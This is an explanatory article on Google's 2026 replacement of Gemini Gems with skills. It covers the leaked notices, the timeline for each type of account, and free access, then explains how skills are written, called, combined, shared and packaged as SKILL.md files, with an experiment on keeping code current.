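# Google's replacement of Gemini Gems with skills: the August 2026 reports, what followed, and how to move a Gem

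## What Gems are and what is replacing them

Google is replacing Gems, the customised versions of its Gemini assistant that users build, with a newer feature called skills. Reports of the plan appeared in August 2026, based on a notice hidden in Google's software, and Google confirmed it in September. In August only paying subscribers had skills, but free accounts now have them too. Gems on personal accounts became read-only on 17 November 2026 and are due to disappear on 17 December (Siddiqui, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire*, 2026). Gems on business and education accounts will last into 2027.

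The Gemini app, which runs on the web and on phones, answers typed or spoken requests. Without Gems, someone who wants the same kind of help every week, in the same style and with the same background, has to explain it all again in each new chat or paste in prompts from a saved document. Google introduced Gems to remove that repetition.

### What a Gem consists of

*Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps*, a Google help guide, defines Gems as customised versions of Gemini for tackling repetitive tasks or getting deep expertise in a new area. Each Gem has a name and can have instructions and knowledge files. The instructions, written in ordinary language, set out what Gemini should do and how it should respond. They are optional, but Google strongly recommends them in its fuller help page, *Use Gems in Gemini Apps*. The knowledge files are documents that Gemini consults when it answers. Each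 Gem also has its own chats. The user picks the Gem before starting a chat, and its instructions apply throughout that conversation.

For example, someone learning Spanish can open the Gemini web app, click New Gem and name it "Spanish tutor". In the instructions box, they write that they have studied for a year and that Gemini should use simple Spanish and explain their mistakes in English at the end of each reply. They attach a vocabulary list from Google Drive, try a sentence or two in the preview box, and save. After that, they can open the Gem, type "hola" and start a lesson. Because the vocabulary list is in Drive, Gemini uses its most recent version, including any words added since the Gem was created. An ordinary Gemini chat doesn't use the Gem's instructions or vocabulary list, so the learner would have to provide them again.

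People who found instructions hard to write could enter a few words and have Gemini expand them. Creating a Gem did not retrain the AI model. Google's publicity sometimes blurred this by describing a Gem as "trained on" a company's brand voice, but the steps in the help pages involve only text and attached files. Anyone who can still open a Gem can therefore copy its instructions into another feature or a plain document, which is simpler than moving a retrained model would have been.

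Google also supplied premade Gems, with instructions already written. Google's *New in Gemini* lists five at launch: Learning coach, for breaking down complex topics; Brainstormer; Career guide; Writing editor, for feedback on grammar and structure; and Coding partner. Users could chat with a premade Gem as it was or edit a copy, though some had no copy option. Google's guide suggested adding a style manual to Writing editor, or the user's skills and career goals to Career guide.

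"Gems from Google Labs" are a separate feature with a confusingly similar name. They are small AI apps and workflows that run on Opal, a Google experiment, and they have their own Google help page, *Create & manage AI mini-apps or custom workflows as Gems*. The language tutor above is an ordinary Gem.

### Why people made them

Google promoted Gems mainly as a way to save effort. When Google (2024) introduced them to organisations, it cited "minimizing repetitive prompting" and suggested using them to check copy against a house style, produce a set of marketing emails from one campaign brief, collect reactions to a product from imagined types of customer, and turn a lesson plan into a game. Standing instructions save the most typing when the rules stay the same but the material changes each time, as in most of these jobs.

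Gems also offered something closer to company. Many of Google's examples were characters (a coach, a chef, a tutor), and users took up the idea. A writer for Android Authority, a technology news site, described working regularly with three Gems, one for Spanish, one for learning to code and one for making music. Each contained some background on the writer's experience so far, how they hoped to use what they learned, and which ways of learning had suited them before. The writer still found dedicated apps such as Duolingo good for the basics of Spanish. Language learners had to build their own Gem because Google's premade Learning coach did not support language learning.

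It is hard to say how many people used Gems this way. Pathak (2026), in *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills*, thought the format had failed because each Gem was a silo that the user had to find and open before it was any help. Someone halfway through an ordinary chat who wanted the tutor's corrections had to leave that chat and go to the tutor. This describes the design fairly and plausibly explains why many people would forget about their Gems. It may not be why Google dropped them, since Pathak's article is a journalist's verdict on the product and does not report how the company made its decision.

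### From paying subscribers to everyone

Google announced Gems on 14 May 2024 at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. In *Get more done with Gemini*, Hsiao (2024) said that subscribers to Gemini Advanced, then the paid version of the assistant, would get them. The examples were a gym buddy, a sous chef, a coding partner and a creative writing guide. The post's sample instruction asked for a running coach who would set a daily plan and be upbeat.

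Google then launched Gems on 28 August 2024 for Gemini Advanced subscribers and organisations that paid for a Gemini add-on to Google Workspace, its accounts and office apps for businesses, schools and other bodies. Free users did not get Gems at this stage. The Decoder, in *Google adds custom chatbots and improved image generation to Gemini*, likened Gems to custom GPTs, the equivalent in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

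Google began rolling out Gems to free users on 13 March 2025, within seven months of releasing them to subscribers. Citron (2025) announced the change in *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost* and suggested a translator, a meal planner or a maths coach as first projects. A footnote restricted the feature to adults and to certain languages. On the same date, Google extended Gems to many cheaper Workspace editions, including Business Starter, the Education editions and the edition for nonprofits (*Deep Research and Gems in the Gemini app are now available*, 2025).

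On 2 July 2025, Google added Gems to the side panel of Docs, Slides, Sheets, Drive and Gmail, so someone drafting a letter could use a copywriting Gem without switching to the Gemini app (Google, 2025). This partly addressed the problem Pathak later described, but only for Workspace customers who had the side panel, and they still had to choose a Gem from it.

Google introduced Gem sharing on 18 September 2025. Until then, each person in a team had to build their own version of a useful Gem. *Introducing Gems sharing in the Gemini app, including admin controls* (2025) described how a Gem's maker could share it with colleagues or people outside the organisation, who could use, edit or copy it. Its example was a marketing lead who writes one "Brand Persona" Gem and shares it with the whole department. The share button was greyed out if a Gem drew on material other than uploaded files and Drive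 files, such as emails or a folder of code. *You can now share your custom Gems in the Gemini app* announced the same feature for consumers, with holiday guides and family meal plans as examples and permissions like those for sharing a Drive file.

Sharing made Gems more useful but also makes their removal more awkward. The owner of a private Gem can decide alone whether it is worth keeping, while a shared Gem may have a dozen users who never saw its instructions and don't know whose account it is in.

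*Google could kill this useful and free Gemini feature* (Android Authority, 2026) reported on 10 August 2026 that Google might replace Gems, which free users had had for about seventeen months, with a feature that was then for subscribers only. Seven weeks later, Google put a banner in the Gems manager, the page where users keep their Gems, announcing that it would start migrating them to skills on 17 November. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is officially killing Gemini Gems*, took the banner as Google's first official statement on the change.

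### What a skill is

A skill is a saved set of instructions, optionally with files, that Gemini can apply within any chat or task. Unlike a Gem, it has no chats of its own.

In its announcement of 30 September, *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* (2026), Google similarly described skills as a form of reusable custom instructions and confirmed that they would replace Gems. Keene (2026), in *The Skill Shift*, a newsletter post for teachers, wrote that "A Gem is a place you go", whereas a skill is something the AI tool can use. For example, a learner opens the Spanish tutor Gem for a lesson, but Gemini can apply a skill with the same rules about simple Spanish and corrections in English in the middle of a chat about booking a hotel in Seville.

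Gems and skills do much the same job for repetitive tasks, and Google has marketed both in nearly the same words. People who used Gems as characters, such as tutors or companions, have to get used to something less like a character. Keene first thought the change made no sense for educators, because a classroom Gem is often a place that pupils go to. She partly came round after noticing that she had stopped building Gems for her own work and had been writing skills instead, though her example was formatting a PowerPoint file to brand guidelines, which is a repetitive task rather than tutoring.

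Li (2026) reports in *Google details Gems to skills migration, including free access* that skills first appeared in Gemini Spark, Google's AI agent for multi-step and scheduled tasks, and reached the main Gemini chat at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also had skills, which Keene had been using for a year. At first, Google's skills had fewer features than Gems. Siddiqui reported that users could not attach files from Drive or share a skill with other people until 17 November, the day personal Gems became read-only.

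Workspace users may also see the word "skills" in Workspace Studio, Google's tool for automating sequences of steps across its office apps. People can write skills there too, and Google's *Allow people to use skills in Studio and Gemini in Workspace* describes them as "pre-set prompt extensions" for recurring work. These skills run in Studio and in the Gemini features inside the office apps, and administrators control them through Studio's settings.

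### Personal, business and education accounts

The type of Google account that holds a Gem determines almost everything about the change, including when the Gem disappears and who can do anything about it.

A personal account is one that somebody opens for themselves, usually with a Gmail address. It may be free or on a paid plan such as Google AI Pro or Ultra. The December date for the removal of Gems applies to both. Skills on personal accounts required a paid plan until late September, when Google dropped that requirement. Gangwar reported the change in *Gemini Skills are expanding to free accounts* (2026), based on a Google support page.

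Google opened skills to users aged 18 and over, while the minimum age in its help guide for using Gems on a personal account is 13, or the local equivalent. Under those limits, a fifteen-year-old who built a Gem for revision cannot move it to a skill, but can still use the instructions by copying them into a document before 17 December and pasting them into an ordinary chat when needed.

A business account belongs to an employer or other organisation, which provides it through Google Workspace. The user signs in with a work address, and the organisation needs a qualifying edition of Workspace, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. An administrator decides which features staff may use and whether they may share Gems outside the organisation. Gems stay on these accounts until at least March 2027. Skills have also been slower to reach them. Google planned to start the Workspace rollout in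 October (McNeal, *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills*, 2026) but then put it on hold (Mehta, *Gemini Skills rollout has hit a speed bump for some users*, 2026).

An education account is a Workspace account that a school, college or university provides under one of Google's Education editions. These accounts also have an administrator, and many of their users are children. They keep Gems the longest, until June 2027, so most schools in the northern hemisphere can use the same Gems for the whole academic year.

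A Gem's category depends on the account it belongs to, not on what the Gem is for. A freelance designer who runs a business from a Gmail address has a personal account, even if she pays Google every month. A teacher who built her classroom Gems in her own Gmail account will lose them in December, while a colleague who built the same ones in a school account has until June. Anyone unsure can open the Gemini app and check which address is signed in when the Gem appears in the list. People who use both a personal and a work account should check both.

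## Judging the August 2026 reports: was the replacement real, and would it cost money?

The August reports were right that Google was preparing to retire Gems in favour of skills. Google never introduced the charge that the headlines warned of, and adults with free accounts can now use skills in ordinary Gemini chats. A reader could have come close to both conclusions in August, because the evidence for a replacement was fairly strong, while the prediction of a charge depended on an assumption about what Google would do in the following ten weeks.

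### The notice in the Gemini web app

The story began with TestingCatalog, a site that covers unreleased features in AI products. It found a notice in the Gemini web app behind a feature flag, a software switch that hides unfinished or unannounced features from ordinary users, and turned the flag on to display it. According to Android Authority's *Worried about losing Gemini Gems?* (2026), the notice announced that Gems were retiring on 20 October and told users to "Save your Gem content or recreate them as skills" to keep their workflows running.

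Software companies often put code on users' devices before they announce what it does. Their developers can then test a feature privately and release it later by changing a setting, without a new version of the app. An outsider who finds the setting can change it in their own browser. Google wrote the text that then appears, but only that person sees it, and they don't learn whether or when Google will change the setting for everyone.

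So the notice was good evidence that somebody at Google had written a retirement message, with a date and a place for users to take their work. People don't usually draft customer instructions for a change that no one is working on. The notice was weaker evidence of a final decision. Android Authority said in its 10 August report that because the notice was not live, Google might not yet have decided and could still keep Gems.

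The date deserved less trust than the plan, because Google moves such dates even when the plan is official. It first intended to retire Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, in late 2025, but delayed to improve Gemini. According to The Next Web's *Google is killing Assistant on phones September 4*, Google then emailed users that the shutdown on Android phones would start on 4 September 2026 and could take several weeks.

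The two-sentence notice also didn't include a price or indicate who would see it. If Google meant to show it to everyone with a Gem, it was advising people on free accounts to recreate their work in a feature they could not open. Google might have been about to give them access, or it might have hoped they would subscribe. If Google meant to show the notice only to subscribers, the advice didn't apply to free accounts. The text was not enough to tell which of these was true.

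### How an end date became a paywall

Android Authority reported in a 10 August headline that Google could kill a useful free feature "in favor of a paid one". Clubic, a French technology site, followed about four hours later with *Google pourrait retirer cette fonction gratuite de Gemini*. In it, Gouin-Peyrot (2026) asked in the headline whether a paid function would replace the free one, and wrote in the opening lines that Google might charge for it. The article's web address contains the claim without qualification, describing Google as quietly removing the free function to replace it with a paid one.

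Android Authority and Clubic published their articles on the same day, and both relied on the same hidden notice, so together they provide only one piece of evidence. Clubic's examples of what people do with Gems (learning a programming language or a foreign language) also match Android Authority's.

Both outlets inferred the cost from Google's terms for Gems and skills at the time, and neither had found a price. Free users could make and use Gems, but skills required a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription and were available only inside the Gemini Spark agent. If Google removed Gems without changing those terms, free users who wanted to keep a customised assistant would have to pay.

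The weak point in the prediction that users would have to pay was the assumption that Google would not change the terms for skills. The notice put the end of Gems ten weeks away, which gave Google time to change them. Android Authority said in the body of its article that either many users would find the tool behind a paywall or Google would open skills to everyone before it ended support for Gems. In the subheading, it argued that Google should open them to everyone, but the headline didn't mention that possibility.

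Spark's limited availability also counted against the paywall theory. Spark was unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. Free users elsewhere could have bought access to skills, but people in these countries could not use them even if they already paid for a Google subscription. If the terms had stayed the same, paying customers across most of Europe would have lost their Gems without a replacement. Google might have accepted that, but it could avoid the problem by letting skills work outside Spark, and then it would have less reason to limit them to Spark's subscribers.

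The history of Gems supported the same conclusion. They started as a paid feature before Google made them free, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google Gemini Gems now available to all users without a subscription*.

The second fact is that Google was already developing skills for several products in April 2026, a month before it launched its Spark agent. TestingCatalog's *Google prepares broader rollout of Skills for Gemini and AI Studio* (2026) described signs that skills were coming to AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, and to the consumer version of Gemini, after an earlier sighting in the enterprise version. Skills were available only in Spark in August, but this therefore looked more like a stage in a rollout than a permanent arrangement.

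Google had eventually made Gems free, but a single precedent is weak evidence. That change took nearly seven months, and Google now had ten weeks. It could also expand access to skills without making them free, and it might have wanted to keep a popular tool as a reason to subscribe. The evidence on 10 August suggested that a replacement was likely, the date was provisional, and free access was somewhat more likely than a charge.

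The sensible response was to copy a Gem's instructions into a document, which took a few minutes and would help whether Google kept Gems, converted them or charged for their successor. Buying a subscription in August just to protect Gems would have been a waste of money. In the United States it would have given early access to skills, which became free within two months, and in Europe it did not include skills at all.

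### The evidence from September

On 9 September Android Authority published an app teardown, an inspection of an app's code for text and features that the company has not yet switched on. The code came from the Google app, which is separate from the web app where TestingCatalog had found the first notice. In a version from the previous week, the advice was unchanged but the date had moved from 20 October to 17 November. In the latest version, Google had rewritten the whole message. The new message was that Gems would "become skills" through an automatic migration on 17 November, and that people would no longer be able to create or edit Gems from 13 October.

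This made the replacement much more likely. Text from an abandoned project tends to sit in an app untouched, but someone at Google had revised this message twice and worked out a sequence of stages. The evidence also no longer came from a single discovery by one outlet.

Automatic migration might also mean free access to skills. Google would presumably want people with free accounts to be able to open their converted Gems, unless it planned to use those Gems to sell them subscriptions. Android Authority still expected a paywall for many users unless Google opened skills, and by extension Spark, to free accounts. It added the usual warning that features found in a teardown may never reach the public, and noted that Google had not announced any plan to retire Gems.

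*Gemini app replacing Gems with skills in November* (Li, 2026) reported on 27 September that a banner at the top of the Gems manager now read "Gems will become skills starting Nov 17, 2026." Google also said that people could use their Gems until they migrated. Users could see the banner without switching on a flag, so it was a public commitment, unlike the earlier messages. The word "starting" was also new, and Gangwar pointed out that a gradual migration might let some Gems last a few days past 17 November.

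The banner still did not make clear whether free users would get skills. On 28 September, its "Learn More" button led to a support page that did not exist. Gangwar thought free access was the logical conclusion, since Google was about to turn everyone's Gems into skills, but could not confirm it. Android Authority asked Google for comment, as it had in August, but neither article includes a reply.

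The missing page was live by the next day, and Gangwar learned from it that adults with personal accounts would not need a subscription. The free account Gangwar checked still showed Gems but not skills, perhaps because Google was releasing the feature in stages.

Google made its formal announcement on 30 September in a post by Tokuno on its blog. Li reported that day that skills had arrived in the main Gemini chat. For people in Europe, this mattered as much as the free access, because skills no longer depended on Spark. McNeal drew on a separate post for Workspace customers, in which Google promised skills in the Gemini app to all Workspace customers and to personal accounts.

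The announcement also corrected the teardown. The hidden message had given 13 October as the date when users could no longer create or edit Gems. In the timetable McNeal reported, skills would begin to reach the Gemini app that day, with the rollout expected to finish by mid-November. The restriction on Gems moved to 17 November for personal accounts.

### The claims and the outcome

| Question | Reports of 10 August | Teardown of 9 September | Outcome |
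|---|---|---|---|
| Would skills replace Gems? | Possibly; Google had confirmed nothing | Probably; Google had revised the message twice | Yes. Google put up a banner in late September and announced the change on 30 September |
| When would Gems end? | 20 October 2026 | 17 November 2026, with no new Gems or edits from 13 October | Read-only on personal accounts from 17 November, with removal due on 17 December; later for organisations |
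| Would users have to recreate Gems by hand? | Yes, or save the contents elsewhere | No; Google would migrate them automatically | Mostly no. Google makes draft skills from Gems, but some files and functions do not carry over |
| Would free users have to pay? | Perhaps, unless Google opened skills to everyone first | Perhaps, on the same condition | No. Adults with free personal accounts have skills |

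The end date of 20 October was the most exact of the August claims and the first to go out of date. Google changed it in its code within a month, and if the December removal goes ahead as planned, personal Gems will have lasted about eight weeks longer. The second leaked date, 17 November, was closer, since Google did act that day, but it froze Gems instead of removing them. None of the hidden messages distinguished personal accounts from business and school accounts, which keep Gems into 2027, so a manager who relied on the August date would have rushed a move that could have waited months.

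The August notice was a poor forecast about manual recreation, because Google's automatic conversion produces a draft skill from each Gem, with its instructions and any supported files. It was still decent advice. Siddiqui recommends that people download files that skills cannot accept, or that exceed the size limit, before Gems disappear, and anyone who saved the contents of their Gems in August already has those files.

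The paywall claim drew readers in, but it had the least evidence. No version of the hidden message included a price. Android Authority deserves credit for raising, on the first day, the possibility that Google would open skills to free users before closing Gems, which is what happened. But its headline, like Clubic's, emphasized the possible paywall instead.

### Who can use skills now, and what still costs money

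Anyone aged 18 or over with a personal Google account can use skills in Gemini chats without a subscription. They are in the app's settings, under Skills. Siddiqui reports that Google included free accounts when it added file attachments and sharing on 17 November.

Teenagers are the exception, because Google let them use Gems but has not made skills available to anyone under 18. They are the only group of free users for whom the August fears came close to being true, and paying for a subscription wouldn't help them because the restriction is based on age.

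Location matters less for skills than it did in August. Spark, Google's agent, is not available in the EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland or the UK, according to the company's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. The same page has a tip that skills are available without a subscription and work in chats. Google's conditions for skills, as Gangwar reported them, cover age and account type but not country. People in Paris or London should therefore have skills in their chats even without Spark.

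Spark itself has also become free in six countries. Google renamed it Tasks in October, so users now find it by switching from Chat to Task above the text box. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced the free access on 17 November, and *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) lists the countries as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Five weeks earlier, Google's post introducing the task mode had named only paying subscribers, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

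On 2 December Google extended the free agent to 184 more markets, for a total of 190. It is still unavailable in Europe. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, puts this down to privacy rules, at least ostensibly, and quotes Woodward as hoping to enable it there next. Kárník (2026), in *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích*, found no change for users in Czechia or the rest of the EEA on 5 December. Kowalski (2026), in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*, reports that the UK does not have it either. Woodward's remark about Europe presumably covers Switzerland. It is unclear whether Nigeria is included, because Simons does not list the new markets.

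A free user in Lyon and another in Toronto can both keep a skill that turns meeting notes into a one-page summary and use it in a chat, but only the user in Toronto can have Spark apply it on a schedule.

Free accounts have tighter limits than paid ones. Kowalski reports that their schedules run at most once a day, which is enough for a morning news digest but not for an hourly inbox check. Google also limits overall use of Gemini, with higher limits on more expensive plans. It measures use by the computing each request requires, so complex requests use up more of the allowance. Google says these limits apply to Gemini's tools and features in general, so using a skill in a chat presumably counts towards them. A free user who runs a demanding skill over several long documents may have to stop sooner than a subscriber would. Gemini displays a warning when the limit is close.

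Some of the agent's newer functions depend on location rather than on a paid plan. Rijo notes that Gemini can phone businesses only in the US, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Users need a US phone number to text it instructions. These limits don't affect skills in chats.

People who subscribed to get skills can cancel without losing them. In October, when Spark still required a subscription, Google said on its help page that anyone who cancelled or moved to a plan without Spark would lose access to the agent but could still use skills in chats. Tasks already in progress would finish, and schedules would pause until the person subscribed again. In countries where Spark has since become free, former subscribers presumably keep the agent too, within the limits of a free account.

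## How a skill works and whether it improves on a Gem

A skill and a Gem can contain the same instructions, but Gemini reads them at different times. It follows a Gem's instructions throughout that Gem's chats, but reads a skill's only when the user calls the skill or a request seems to match it. Skills therefore suit jobs that come up in the middle of other work, and one chat can use several of them. But Gemini can also fail to use a relevant skill or apply a skill the user didn't want.

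### Writing the skill

The quickest way to make a skill is to ask for one in an ordinary chat. Pathak suggests starting with "create a skill for me that" and then describing the job at length, by voice if that is easier. When Pathak asked for a proofreader that would catch silly mistakes, Gemini produced a skill named "draft-proofreader" with more detailed instructions than the request.

Those extra instructions are worth reading before use. Pathak wanted a list of errors to fix by hand, because an AI model that corrects typos may introduce new problems. If the drafted instructions tell Gemini to correct the text, the skill will do something its owner didn't intend, and the owner may not notice for some time.

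People who want control over the wording can instead fill in a form with boxes for a name, a description and the instructions. The name can contain hyphens but no spaces. Pathak found the form in October under Settings, then Skills, then Create Manually. By mid-November the Skills page on the web was under a menu called Customize, according to HelenTech's *Gemini アプリの「スキル」、他のユーザーとの共有に対応* (2026). Google also recommends ready-made skills that users can adapt. In Spark, typing "interview me" starts a conversation to help users set up a first skill.

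In Gemini Enterprise, the assistant Google sells to companies through its cloud business, Gemini does not draw on the conversation when it drafts a skill, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*. Someone who has spent half an hour getting Gemini to produce a good newsletter therefore can't just ask it to "make a skill that does this". The consumer app may behave differently, but it is safer to include the rules and a sample of the finished newsletter in the request.

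### Calling it, or letting Gemini find it

Accounts differ on how users call a skill. Li reported in September that they type "/" in the main prompt box. Pathak reported the same in October, adding that typing only a slash lists all the user's skills. After the November update, HelenTech and Siddiqui (2026), in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*, described an "@" mention instead.

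Both the slash and "@" work in Gemini Enterprise, according to Google's documentation. The slash opens a menu of skills only, while "@" opens a general menu of things the user can mention. In Chrome's Gemini panel, a slash opens the skills menu, according to Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience*. The consumer app probably accepts both symbols too, since none of the November accounts mentions the slash being removed. If one opens no menu, users can try the other.

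Neither symbol is required in Gemini Enterprise, where a user can also write "use the brand voice skill to review this" or let Gemini choose a skill based on its description. *8 Tips for Writing Agent Skills*, a guide for developers, explains that an agent always loads the short summary at the top of a skill and loads the rest when needed. If the summary is vague, Gemini may never load the instructions.

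A skill described as "Helps with writing" could match almost any request, so it might interfere with a birthday message or a complaint to the council. A better description is "Turns notes into the monthly shop newsletter; use when asked to write or shorten the newsletter", which names the task and includes words Gemini can look for in a request. Google Cloud recommends putting such trigger words in the description.

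In the consumer product, Gemini can also use a skill without being asked when it is relevant to a task, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. People can also name the skill they want for a task or scheduled action. HelenTech reports that Gemini uses shared skills automatically too. When a rule must apply every time, such as including a legal notice at the foot of a letter, naming the skill is more reliable than relying on Gemini to choose it.

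Once Gemini has the skill, it applies the instructions to whatever is already in the chat. To use the proofreader, Pathak pastes in a draft and calls the skill, and Gemini lists the mistakes. If the skill has files attached, Gemini uses those too. The draft stays in the chat, so the user can then ask for a headline or a shorter version.

A Gem applies one set of rules to the whole chat, so it is less flexible than a skill but easier to follow, because users know which instructions are in force. The nearest equivalent in Gemini Enterprise is the "New chat" option on the Skills page, which opens a new conversation with the chosen skill already mentioned.

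### Using two skills together

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop emails customers a monthly newsletter. One skill covers the newsletter's length, headings and order of items. A second contains the shop's brand guidelines, which also apply to posters and replies to complaints. The owner pastes in notes about a repair class and a delivery of children's bikes, then calls both skills. Gemini should produce a newsletter with the right structure and tone.

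In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to rebook a hotel room and send a confirmation, and Gemini uses a travel-booking skill and an email-writing skill at the same time. Pathak describes using skills in sequence. The first researches a topic, the second turns the findings into a digest in the user's style, and the third emails the digest to colleagues or saves it as a document.

The brand skill might not need a command. Google Cloud wrote the description of its sample skill, a brand-voice reviewer, so that Gemini would use it when someone asks to "review, edit, or draft customer-facing text". A newsletter is customer-facing text, so Gemini could add the reviewer even if the owner calls only the newsletter skill.

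The two can conflict. The sample reviewer includes an instruction to avoid unverified claims. If the newsletter skill calls for an opening line about why this is the best repair shop in town, Gemini cannot follow both instructions. Google Cloud's guide gives no order of priority for such cases. Gemini might drop the boast, keep it, or soften it to "a favourite with local cyclists", which is also unverified. The owner would get no warning that Gemini had made a choice, and it might choose differently next month.

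The simplest remedy is to write the priority into one of the skills: "If the brand guidelines are also in use, follow them on wording and follow this skill on length and order." Another is to ask for the newsletter first and then for a check against the brand rules. The brand rules then take priority, and the owner can see what the check changed. Giving each skill a separate subject prevents most conflicts. For example, a newsletter skill that covers only structure will contain few instructions about tone.

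With Gems, the owner would have put both sets of rules into one newsletter Gem and noticed the contradiction while writing it, or at least had only one text to check. But the poster Gem and the complaints Gem would each have needed their own copy of the brand rules, so a new slogan would have meant editing every copy. With skills, the owner changes the slogan once. This is probably the most useful part of the change for anyone who maintains more than two or three Gems with overlapping instructions.

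### Attached files and sharing

On 16 November, Google began letting people attach files to a skill from Google Drive, Google Photos or Gemini Notebook (its tool for collecting and asking questions about source material), as well as from their own device. HelenTech found that Drive and Notebook attachments worked on both a personal account and a Workspace account. The option appears when someone creates a skill by hand or uploads one, and limits on size and file type apply.

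Siddiqui reports that a skill's files from Drive and Notebook update in real time. If the shop keeps its prices in a Drive spreadsheet, next month's newsletter will have the new prices without any change to the skill. A file from the owner's laptop is presumably a fixed copy that the owner must replace. The risk with live files is that anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can change what the skill produces. Gems already worked with live Drive files, so skills have only caught up with them on this point.

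To share a skill, its owner opens the Skills page on the web and gives people View or Edit permission. Recipients get an email and can look over the skill before installing it. The mobile app does not yet offer sharing.

Sharing a skill does not share its Drive files, so the owner has to share those separately. If the shop's owner shares the newsletter skill with a new assistant but forgets to share the price list, the assistant will have the instructions without the prices. Gemini might say it cannot open the file, or it might write a fluent newsletter with no prices or wrong ones. The owner should share the file too and ask the assistant to do a trial run, because the file will always open in a test from the owner's own account.

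View is the sensible default because the assistant only needs to run the skill, and Edit would let them rewrite instructions that other people depend on. In Gemini Enterprise, skills that colleagues share are read-only, and administrators can require approval before anyone shares one, according to Google Cloud's *Manage skills*.

### The SKILL.md file

Under the form in the app there is a file format. Anthropic introduced it for Claude in 2025, and other companies have since adopted it. Google Cloud describes Gemini Enterprise's skills as built on "the open skills standard". Each skill is a package with one compulsory file, SKILL.md, which is ordinary text with simple formatting marks. The bicycle shop's could look like this:

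```
---
name: shop-newsletter
description: Turns notes into the shop's monthly email newsletter. Use when asked to write, shorten or update the newsletter.
---

Write 250 to 300 words under three short headings.
Put the date of the next repair class first.
Take prices only from the price list.
End with the opening hours.
```

Gemini uses the lines between the dashes as the summary for matching. In Gemini Enterprise, the name can have up to 64 characters (only lower-case letters, numbers and single hyphens), and the description up to 1,024. The instructions below can run to 500,000 characters, far more than most people should write.

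A package can also include three folders. The first holds scripts, small programs in Python or Bash that do a job the same way each time. A correct script can add up a column of figures without the arithmetic mistakes a language model may make. The second folder holds reference material that Gemini loads only when needed, and the third holds templates and images for the finished product. Users upload the package as a ZIP archive because the editor in the Gemini Enterprise web app creates only the single text file.

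Skills are easier to move than Gems because they use an open format, while Gems worked only in Google's products. Google's developers published a skill for programmers that people can install with other companies' tools. The text in a SKILL.md file should be useful to any assistant that reads the format, but a script or an instruction to search Gmail will work only if the assistant has the tools it needs.

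It would be a mistake to assume that everything in the company product also works on a personal account.

| Feature | Gemini Enterprise | Gemini app on a personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and instructions | Documented, with exact limits | Pathak found the same three boxes and a similar rule for names |
| Automatic use | Documented; Gemini matches requests to the description | Google confirms it, and the description presumably plays the same part |
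| Calling a skill | "/" or "@" | "/" in Li's and Pathak's accounts, "@" in Siddiqui's and HelenTech's |
| Using several skills together | No rule for conflicts | Google gives an example with two skills |
| Uploading a skill | A SKILL.md file or a ZIP archive | Siddiqui and HelenTech mention uploads; the format is probably the same |
| Scripts inside a skill | Python and Bash | Unconfirmed |

Google has separate help pages for the consumer app on creating skills and on writing effective ones. These are a better starting point than the instructions for companies for anyone planning to upload a package with scripts to a personal account.

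### Are skills more advanced?

A skill, like a Gem, only gives the model text to read, so moving a tutor's rules from a Gem to a skill does not improve them. Android Authority wrote in its subheading for Pathak's guide that skills give chats "superpowers", which is wrong if it means that skills make Gemini more intelligent.

Skills organise instructions in a more advanced way than Gems. People can use them anywhere, combine them, attach them to scheduled tasks and, in Gemini Enterprise at least, include working programs. However, some tools that work in Gems, such as Deep Research, do not yet work in skills. The new abilities also do not much help a learner who wants an hour of Spanish conversation under one set of rules.

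The most striking figures in favour of skills come from an experiment by Google staff, reported in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026). The experiment aimed to stop AI models from writing outdated code. A model's training data ends at a fixed date, so the model tends to use software libraries that programmers have since abandoned. Google's models lacked the information needed to write programs that call the latest Google models.

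The two developers wrote a skill that explained what the Gemini API can do, described the current models and libraries, gave short code samples and listed the official documentation. They then collected 117 requests for Python or TypeScript code and ran them with and without the skill. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview performed best, rising from 28.2% (33 successful answers) without the skill to 96.6% (113) with it. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both started at 6.8%. With the skill, they reached 96% and 87%, according to Google's notes on it, which are reproduced in agskills.dev's *gemini api dev*. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less, and Schmid and McDonald attribute the difference to the newer models' stronger reasoning.

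This is good evidence that a skill can supply facts a model lacks. It does not show that skills are better than Gems, because the test compared using a skill with using neither. A Gem with the same text about current libraries might have produced much of the same improvement, since the model's problem was missing information.

The two runs also differed in more than the skill. In the run without it, the developers put the requests straight to the model. In the other, the model had the skill, the standing instructions from Google's command-line coding tool, and a tool for downloading documentation. Some of the gain may have come from looking up the answer. The measure was also narrow, because code could pass by using a current library and still contain a bug.

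Most people also use Gems for a different kind of problem. The skill gave the coding model a fact it was missing. The bicycle shop's newsletter needs a certain tone and length, which Gemini can already manage when asked. A newsletter that starts out decent but a little long has far less room to improve than a coding model that went from 28% to 97%.

A fair test would give Gemini the same instructions as a Gem, as a skill called by name, and as a skill it has to find itself, then compare its responses to the same requests. The Gem and the named skill would probably perform similarly, because Gemini would be reading the same text in both cases. The skill Gemini has to find could do worse when Gemini didn't recognize that the skill applied to a request.

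Schmid and McDonald mention that Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers, similarly found that direct instructions in a file named AGENTS.md can work better than skills. Coding agents read that file at the start of a job, whatever the request, so its instructions resemble a Gem's more than a skill's. The result concerns programming, not newsletters or Spanish lessons, but it is more relevant to comparing Gems with skills than the 117 coding requests are, and it favours the Gem's approach.

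### When a skill does more harm than good

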